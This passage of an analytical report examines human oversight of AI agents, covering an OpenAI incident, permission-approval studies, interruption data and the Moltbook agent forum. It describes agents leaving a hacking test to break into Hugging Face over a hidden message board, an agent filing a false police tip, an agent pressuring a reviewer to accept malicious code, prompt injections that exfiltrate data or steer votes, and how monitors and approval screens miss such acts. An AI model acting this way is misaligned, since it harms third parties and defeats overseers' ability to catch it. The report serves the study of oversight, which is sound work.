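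These percentages do not transfer directly to agents' logs, which are more complicated than a clock face and sometimes more interesting. Tired watchers also did not cause OpenAI's failures, since nobody was reading the message board all day and software alerted people when it detected a problem. The experiments are better evidence against trying to solve the problem by hiring readers. At 15 seconds an item, each reader would get through 1,920 items in an eight-hour shift, and Mackworth's participants were already doing worse after half an hour.

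### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the attack got as far as it did partly because the test ran without protections that the company uses elsewhere. AI monitors already covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

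If so, there would have been ample time to intervene, since responders took five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping the tests. But the claim is only about how soon staff would have noticed. An alert reached staff on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. That rule would matter at least as much as alerting them earlier.

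OpenAI makes similar claims for the safeguards on its public products. In preliminary experiments, a second AI model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each recording it checked. OpenAI also found that giving agents the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure, which would have reduced the need for people to notice attacks.

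The case is weaker for OpenAI's classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests from the public. They would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they could also flag an agent doing exactly what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had switched them off to measure everything the models could do. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they did not investigate this. A classifier that blocks the whole test prevents the attack, but it does not help staff notice when an agent leaves the test and attacks a real company.

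Hindsight is a problem for all these claims, because a monitor adjusted after an attack should be good at recognising that attack. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it deliberately improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed. It does not make clear how much of that improvement went into the monitoring it had running by August.

A fair test would use the monitor as it was in June, before anyone at OpenAI knew what to look for. An outside evaluator could run it on records from May to July, mixed with records of ordinary work, and count both the problems it found and its false alarms. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for these checks. If 20,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have 200 false alerts to examine. At half an hour each, that is 100 hours of work, and a genuine alert could wait a long time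 for review.

The evaluator should then try kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen, because the next group of agents may not use a message board. The on-call staff need testing too. OpenAI could stage a harmless incident on a Saturday night without warning them, and measure the time from the agent's first forbidden action until the last agent stops. This would measure the whole left side of the inequality, whereas running a monitor on old records measures only part of it.

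### When one action does the harm

Some harms leave no time to intervene. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. The police had marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

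At OpenAI, agents spent days building up to an attack, and somebody could have interrupted them. But an agent can send a false tip with one click, and a person who read its log a minute later would be too late to prevent it.

If the police had taken the tip seriously, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. An overseer who found the tip that afternoon could still have prevented this by telephoning the police. Overseers might therefore have had days to act, but two months was too slow. Preventing the submission itself would have required a check, by a person or by software, before the agent pressed the button.

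## Do people use the power to approve or interrupt well?

An approval step would have stopped the false tip from reaching the Philadelphia police only if the reviewer had read the tip and rejected it. People asked to approve an action usually judge it from a short prompt, while people who interrupt an agent must notice on their own that its work is going wrong. Researchers have tested how well people approve far more thoroughly than how well they interrupt.

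### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Rates this high suggest carelessness but do not prove it. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5%.

People seem to read a plan for a whole task more closely than a prompt that shows one command. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, though some of them probably reject safe plans because they want the job done another way.

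Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them also among the 80, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

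In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." To check these self-reports, researchers have to plant requests that a careful person would refuse.

### What people do with a dangerous request

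In a coding study run in a purpose-built environment, Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

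Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose, so a programmer who might delete her own company's database would probably check more carefully than they did.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

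Sometimes an approval request shows no sign of a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

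Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
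| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen, the experiment was too small to tell. The true effect of the arrangement could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

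People outside the software industry also approved many questionable actions in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of these overreaches.

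The others may not all have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and may well have been glad it offered. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

People also miss faults when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects.

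The four studies differ in almost every respect, so these percentages can't be used to rank their participants. Half the requests in one experiment were unsafe, and so were seven of 18 actions in another, but Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session. In real use, agents probably make dangerous requests only rarely, and people tend to miss what they rarely see, so the more encouraging results may overstate how well people review requests in practice.

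### Fatigue, trust and lost practice

"Approval fatigue" explains only some of these failures. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this drop compares different people. Even early in a session, before they had time to get tired, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

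Another likely cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, even when the system is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues explain it with the theory that people think in two ways, one quick and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Overseeing an agent requires slow thinking, but someone who is trying to finish a job and has to keep clicking "approve" is likely to fall back on quick thinking.

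In a Microsoft Research study, people used an agent to order a pizza online. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and one participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a later study often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

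Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% on the old screen, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the old screen.

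The programmers in the Dissanayake study were overconfident too. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People sometimes accept bad work because they are too trusting and sometimes because they can't see what is wrong with it.

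Automation may also make that kind of skill scarcer, as Lisanne Bainbridge warned in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which Dissanayake and colleagues cite. Because failures are rare, the person left to handle them gets the least practice at the hardest part of the job.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can disengage and lose their skills long before any failure reveals it. A programmer who has spent ten years changing databases by hand may see at once that an agent's command would lock every customer out. After several years of approving an agent's commands, she may miss the problem, and a colleague who has only approved commands may never learn to spot it.

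There is little direct evidence that heavy use of AI erodes the judgement of people who oversee AI agents. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". In their experiment, though, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing defects. They should have done worse if heavy use quickly ruined judgement. But the experiment tested only 36 people, in a single session each, so it could easily have missed a slow decline.

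### Does adding a person improve on the software?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This can be true even when AI helps people. For example, a doctor who uses AI may make better diagnoses than she would by herself but worse ones than the AI would make without her.

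The AI systems in those experiments are at least two years old, which is a long time in this field. The average result is also a poor guide to how any particular reviewer will do. A reviewer with knowledge the AI lacks can correct it, but one with less knowledge than the AI may overrule it when it is right.

In a more recent experiment by Yan, an AI model screened the agent's 18 actions for 44 of the participants. It let eight run and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

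If the software had blocked every action it referred to participants, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task needed, and handled 15 of the 18 actions correctly. The software and the participants together averaged about 14.4. By this measure, adding people made the result slightly worse, but it also let more of the user's work get done, and some users may have wanted the extra actions.

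The comparison is more one-sided in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People help more when they can do something besides say yes or no. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several recent studies in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. One system in those studies, Magentic-UI, lets people edit the agent's plan and take over its browser. Even so, when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave Magentic-UI to 12 first-time users, the users and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts at three set tasks wrong.

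### Requests that people refused

Even an inattentive reviewer is still better than none if an agent has no other safeguard. The participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach while letting the agent complete 94% of the work it was supposed to do.

People have also refused dangerous requests outside experiments. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, some of them from sessions where an employee had refused to approve the action. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent pressured a human reviewer to accept malicious code and the reviewer refused, although AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

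Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to high-stakes production systems themselves. This is consistent with the results of its experiment, which measured how people typically respond to a stream of prompts. An engineer who sets aside an hour to examine one change to a payment system is doing a different task from a tester who clicks through dozens of commands.

### Interrupting an agent at work

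The main evidence on interruption comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual actions from its public API, through which other companies use its models, but could not link them into sessions. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. To protect users' privacy, Claude rather than Anthropic's staff read and classified the sessions.

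As people gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted more. New users used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

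Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each step, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two averages do not show that the same people both approved less and interrupted more.

Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have chosen harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have found the setting to change this yet.

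The study does not show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. When a user stops Claude halfway through rewriting a file, nobody knows whether it would have introduced a serious fault or completed a good repair. Anthropic also did not count the turns that users should have interrupted but didn't, so an interruption rate of 9% could be far too low or more than enough.

Most interruptions seem to have had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a harmful action was not among the common reasons.

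On the most complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings that Kostov reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Across all tasks, Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

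The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been supervising less carefully, but they may also have had less to correct. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often and when users step in, how much of the work they do, and whether they hand control back. These measures describe users' habits but don't show whether a user stepped in at the right moment.

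A better test would resemble Anthropic's experiment with dangerous prompts. Researchers could have an agent begin something harmful midway through a long task and count how many people stop it before it does harm. The Dissanayake study comes closest, because it compared hidden defects with visible failures. Participants readily recognised faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed it when everything seemed to pass.

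A visible failure may also make people more alert, though not for long. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, someone who has just caught an agent making a mistake will watch it closely for a few minutes and then go back to trusting it.

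### When each power helps

Prior approval works best when requests are few. A typical decision took 33 seconds on the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that speed, three requests would take less than two minutes, but 200 would take nearly two hours, and programmers are unlikely to spend that much of a working day on them.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers, though. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending, deleting, sending and private data. Each rule let the agent always act, barred it from acting or made it ask first, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18. But when the agent asked to do something beyond its task, they approved 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. Yan could not establish why, partly because people who had chosen "never"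 did not see those prompts.

Participants in Yan's study felt in control under all three arrangements, including the one in which they blocked the least. An organisation therefore can't find out whether approval is working by asking the reviewers. Green objects that human oversight of government algorithms creates false reassurance, and this objection applies to the reviewers as well as to the public.

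Human approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its API appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would make eight requests per thousand actions. It would also need to recognise them, since an agent that mistakes a permanent deletion for a temporary one will not ask. Interruption suits reversible actions, or harm that builds up slowly, because the agent has usually done something wrong before anyone stops it.

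A system that can identify which of its work needs checking also saves its reviewers time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would have missed that one needed a third more human review.

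The reviewer must also be competent, but the kind of competence needed depends on the job. Programming skill helped people find hidden defects in code. Yet in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that knowledge of the subject mattered more than coding skill, and that people who knew the subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. An accountant may be the best person to notice that an agent has applied the wrong tax rule, even if only a programmer could find the faulty line of code.

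Competent people still need enough time. Participants in the Dissanayake study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A reviewer who has to clear a request every 20 seconds has no time to test the code. Someone who interrupts an agent can take the time they need to check its work after stopping it, as long as the agent has not yet done anything permanent.

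## What happens when humans may not post

Someone who approves or interrupts an agent can at least tell it yes, no or stop, but Moltbook's rules don't let the public tell the agents anything. If one agent advises another to switch off its owner's firewall, a security engineer reading the exchange is not allowed to warn against it. Some people think human posts would make such forums safer, while others worry that they would let people manipulate the agents. Moltbook is a poor test of either view because it never really kept humans from posting.

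### How people got in

A Wired reporter posted on Moltbook disguised as an agent and found it fairly easy with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* Agents post by sending a request to the site's API, and a person can send the same request. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script.

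In February 2026, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA checks that visitors are human by giving them a task that is difficult for software. Moltbook's version required agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but *When Agents Talk* points out that people could solve it by hand or give it to an AI model. Even when the test worked, it could show only that a machine had solved the puzzle, not who had decided to post or written the text.

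Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a mathematical puzzle that Moltbook added on 25 February. In the following week, the share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The operators relaxed the rules on following other agents when they added the puzzle, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it did not keep spam out.

For the site's first few days, the security hole that Wiz found also let people take over other people's agents. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the whole database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported it. Moltbook finished closing the hole about three hours after Wiz first contacted it on 31 January. A post from before then could have come from a stranger rather than the agent or its owner.

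### How many owners were there?

Wiz found 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents in the database, an average of about 88 agents each. That average is misleading because Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered at least 500,000 accounts himself, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. If the total includes his accounts, the other owners had an average of no more than about 59 agents each.

By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to the agent profiles they collected had exactly one agent. They concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, meaning large groups of accounts under one person's control.

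The two counts cover different agents. Wiz counted every registration, including accounts that never posted, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about 108,000 profiles over a longer period. One person can also open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Some may have existed only to register an agent.

There is also evidence of at least one bot farm. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to one person. However, the comments were more varied than Li expected from a single operator, so several people may have run the accounts, almost certainly together.

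### Owners who never post

An owner can influence the forum without pretending to be an agent, by writing their agent's configuration file. For this reason, *When Agents Talk* concludes that an agent works more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. This reasonably describes how the software works, but the study did not compare owners' files with what their agents wrote, so it does not show how much of a typical post comes from the owner.

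Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for owners' influence in public profiles and found very little. The wording of owners' X biographies overlapped with their agents' descriptions by only 1.9%. Owners tended to call themselves founders or engineers, while agents called themselves helpful assistants. But an X biography doesn't show what instructions an owner gave her agent, and a cryptocurrency founder could easily tell hers to write poetry.

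The evidence for the operators' influence is stronger. On 8 February, they limited how much a new agent could do in its first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. The operators also influenced what agents wrote. Many readers noticed that agents called their owners "my human". Li found this phrase in the operators' instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

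### Can timing reveal who is posting?

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by a person. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores zero.

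Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%), and left the rest undecided. Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention outside the forum. The earliest posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism (a religion based on lobsters) came from accounts with irregular timing. None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous account.

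But an account with irregular timing may still be fully automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study and found that 99 had irregular timing. One had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for any human.

Moltbook also changed the schedule partway through Li's two-week study, telling agents to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a day, then every half-hour for the next ten hours, would score about 1.13. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

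Li's main check on the method was an outage in early February, after which every agent needed a new access key. Human-influenced and autonomous accounts should have returned at different times, but Li reports in one place that the human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that the autonomous ones did. The dates are also doubtful. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart, and *When Agents Talk* lists posts from more than three hours after the supposed start. The 54.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many agents had people prompting them.

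### Why a post does not show whose idea it was

Suppose an agent posts that agents need somewhere to talk where humans can't read what they say. Readers can't tell from the post alone where the idea came from. The agent's owner may have typed the sentence, told the agent to complain about surveillance, or given it a rebellious personality weeks earlier and forgotten about it. The agent may also have produced the idea after reading similar posts, without any encouragement.

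Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Fortune that the site mixed human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing" in which a person guides the topic. The middle category is the hardest to detect because the agent does write the words. An investigator would need the owner's prompts, the configuration files and the agent's log to find out whose idea a post was, and the public cannot see any of them.

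Some owners are open about their role. Eve Washington, a journalist, built an agent called EveMolty to report on Moltbook for her, and it posted requests for information there under its own name. In The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves* (2026), EveMolty describes its job as working out "which parts are theater versus real coordination". Washington and the Wired reporter both used an account on Moltbook to investigate it. The forum's rules allow her method but forbid the Wired reporter's, so they restrict how people take part more than whether they do.

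### Do agents correct one another?

If agents already warn each other about bad advice, they have less need of humans to do it. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained a word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "should" and "how to", as 18.4% of the posts did. Comments with cautionary words such as "unsafe" and "risky" made up a larger share of the replies to these posts than to others.

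Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating one another without human oversight. Their method is too crude to establish that, because it would count "Should agents have names?" as action-inducing and "Names are risky" as a warning. Manik and Wang also assume that no human wrote any of the posts or comments. They have no data on whether agents followed the instructions, and a warning helps little if the agents have already run the command.

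Some agents may well write warnings, but the votes show little sign that the community regulated itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that posted the most content classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

### Do agents influence one another?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents changed what they wrote in response to others. Their data covered 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so posts about similar things had similar numbers.

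In one test, the researchers divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and found the most and least popular posts in each group. An agent that learned from votes should have moved closer to its popular posts in the next ten. On average, agents moved no closer than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random. In another test, the researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more like the one it had commented on than would be expected by chance.

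*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites conflicting work in which agents did shift towards the kind of content that received upvotes. Li and colleagues studied less than two weeks of agents' posts and replies, and did not study what agents did outside the forum. An agent could install a malicious program on another agent's advice and then carry on posting about philosophy as before. Their results make a shared culture unlikely, but they provide little evidence about whether one bad instruction can do harm.

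### Do agents hold conversations?

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the forum's first three and a half days. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Both studies mapped who replied to whom and how long the exchanges lasted.

| | Holtz, first 3.5 days | Zerhoudi and colleagues, 40 days |
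|---|---|---|
| Posts that received a comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Typical wait for the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Replies to comments | 93.5% of comments got none | In 85.6% of threads, no comment got one |
| Links between agents that went both ways | 19.7% | 3.3% |

The studies measured some of these things differently, so the table does not show exactly how the forum changed. But both found that agents commented quickly and rarely continued the exchange. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered.

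Some of this may reflect the agents' instructions more than any lack of ability. Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. The operators then made checking for replies the top priority, but over the few days left in the study, agents were no more likely to take part in threads they had started. A longer study might have found a change.

The studies agree that Moltbook had many posts but very little sustained discussion. This makes it less likely that agents were plotting together in public, but also less likely that they would discuss and remember a correction.

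### Manipulation through agents' accounts

*When Agents Talk* covers 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February. An AI model sorted the posts by type of harm, and people reviewed a sample of about 400. The model classed 18.28% of all posts as harmful, but most of these were in the manipulative language category, where the reviewers disagreed with it most often. The 3,378 posts (1.48%) classed as malicious are a more useful measure, and a security specialist also checked them. They included scams, attempts to steal access keys and instructions to install untrustworthy software.

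Two spam campaigns on 31 January, probably run by one person, produced 7,179 posts. In one, an account published 4,999 posts in a single minute, each with the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". A reader who saw only the feed might have thought that thousands of agents were turning against people. The other campaign's posts contained a prompt injection, disguised as a system message, to make agents upvote and follow certain accounts.

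Both campaigns took place before Moltbook added its CAPTCHA. The study shows what agents were exposed to but not how much harm resulted, because it did not measure how many agents obeyed the injected instructions.

### Would human posts make a forum safer?

The best argument for letting people post is that they know things agents don't. Agents running on the same model may all miss a mistake that an engineer might recognise from experience. People can also answer an agent's questions about what its owner would want, or tell it that the photograph it is sharing shows someone's child. They could do this faster by replying to the agent than by trying to find its owner.

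Agents may not pay attention, though. Li and colleagues wrote 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts, and 30 of them got no comments. These posts were requests rather than warnings and gave no sign that people had written them, so a warning labelled as human-written might do better. Still, few agents are likely to act on a single warning in a feed this busy.

Project Vend gives better evidence of what people do when they can talk to an agent freely. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some things away, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal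 cubes for less than they cost, and the shop lost money.

Some customers tried to help. One suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius set up a service for them. Another questioned the 25% staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius accepted the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

A warning worked better in a later phase of the project. An employee messaged the agents running the shop to propose agreeing on a price for onions to be delivered months later, and the agents responded enthusiastically. They dropped the idea after another employee messaged them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

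Project Vend shows that customers can use the same channel to give an agent good advice and to manipulate it, and that the agent may be bad at telling the two apart. It cannot show whether customers' messages did more good than harm overall, because there was no comparison shop where customers were unable to talk to the agent. The customers were also colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent, Claudius, and they may have been unusually persistent.

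The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, is closer to a forum. It gives several agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal while the public watches. When it opened in April 2025, viewers could also write in the chat. The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. Viewers could suggest a better fundraising site or distract the agents with a game, so the total doesn't reliably show what the agents could achieve alone. Closing the chat gives researchers better evidence of that, but it also stops viewers from telling an agent that it has misread a web page.

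### Does a ban keep manipulators out?

The main argument against human posts is that anyone who can write where agents read can attempt a prompt injection. Attackers also have an easier task than people who offer corrections, because a correction may have to persuade many agents and stay in their memory, while an attacker may need only one agent to obey a single post. That is enough if the agent has access to its owner's email.

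But Moltbook's ban did not remove this danger, because attackers used agents' accounts. A scammer with a script could publish thousands of messages as an agent. The ban excluded only people willing to follow the rules, such as a security engineer who wanted to post a warning under her own name. Allowing labelled human posts on Moltbook would probably have added fairly little to the existing risk.

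The ban would be more useful on a forum that could reliably verify its members, such as one run by a company for its own agents. Strangers there would have no easy way to write to the agents, so opening the forum to the public would create a new risk. Labelling human posts could also backfire. Developers train AI models to follow people's instructions, so an agent might trust a post more if it were labelled as human. No study of Moltbook tested this, because the site had no labelled human posts.

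### People in disguise and agents out of sight

Humans posing as agents mislead observers. The posts are public, but readers may blame an agent for a hostile plan that a person wrote as a joke, or overlook a fraudster because the account appears to belong to a harmless program. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that weak verification and badly protected keys let people impersonate agents on a large scale. Better evidence of who controls each account would help.

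When agents talk where nobody expects them to, as OpenAI's did on their improvised message board, the problem is that nobody reads their messages. Moltbook's private messages posed a milder version of this problem. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the exposed database, some containing credentials for other services, including OpenAI access keys. Someone with a legitimate reason to look would have needed access to those messages, since verifying who owned the agents would not have revealed them.

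Allowing labelled human posts would not solve either problem. It would give honest people less reason to disguise themselves, but scammers would still want to look like agents. It would also do nothing about hidden channels, because people cannot post warnings in channels they do not know about.

### What a fair comparison would measure

To find out whether human posts make agents safer, researchers could set up several forums with the same models, instructions and tools, and randomly choose which ones allow labelled human posts. They would need to compare whole forums, because agents in the same forum read the same posts. Ten thousand posts from two forums would still give them only two cases to compare.

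A third group of forums could receive the same human-written messages labelled as coming from agents. If agents followed a correction more often when they thought a person had written it, the researchers would know that the label mattered as well as the advice. The researchers would also have to control every account, so that people could not pose as agents in the forums where humans may not post.

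The researchers could then plant false claims and unsafe but harmless instructions, such as a request to send a dummy password to an outside address. They would need to record:

- how many agents acted on each one, including away from the forum;
- how long it took for someone to correct it, and whether agents still followed the correction a week later;
- how many agents obeyed harmful or mistaken advice from people;
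- how much useful work the agents completed, and how many hours people spent helping them.

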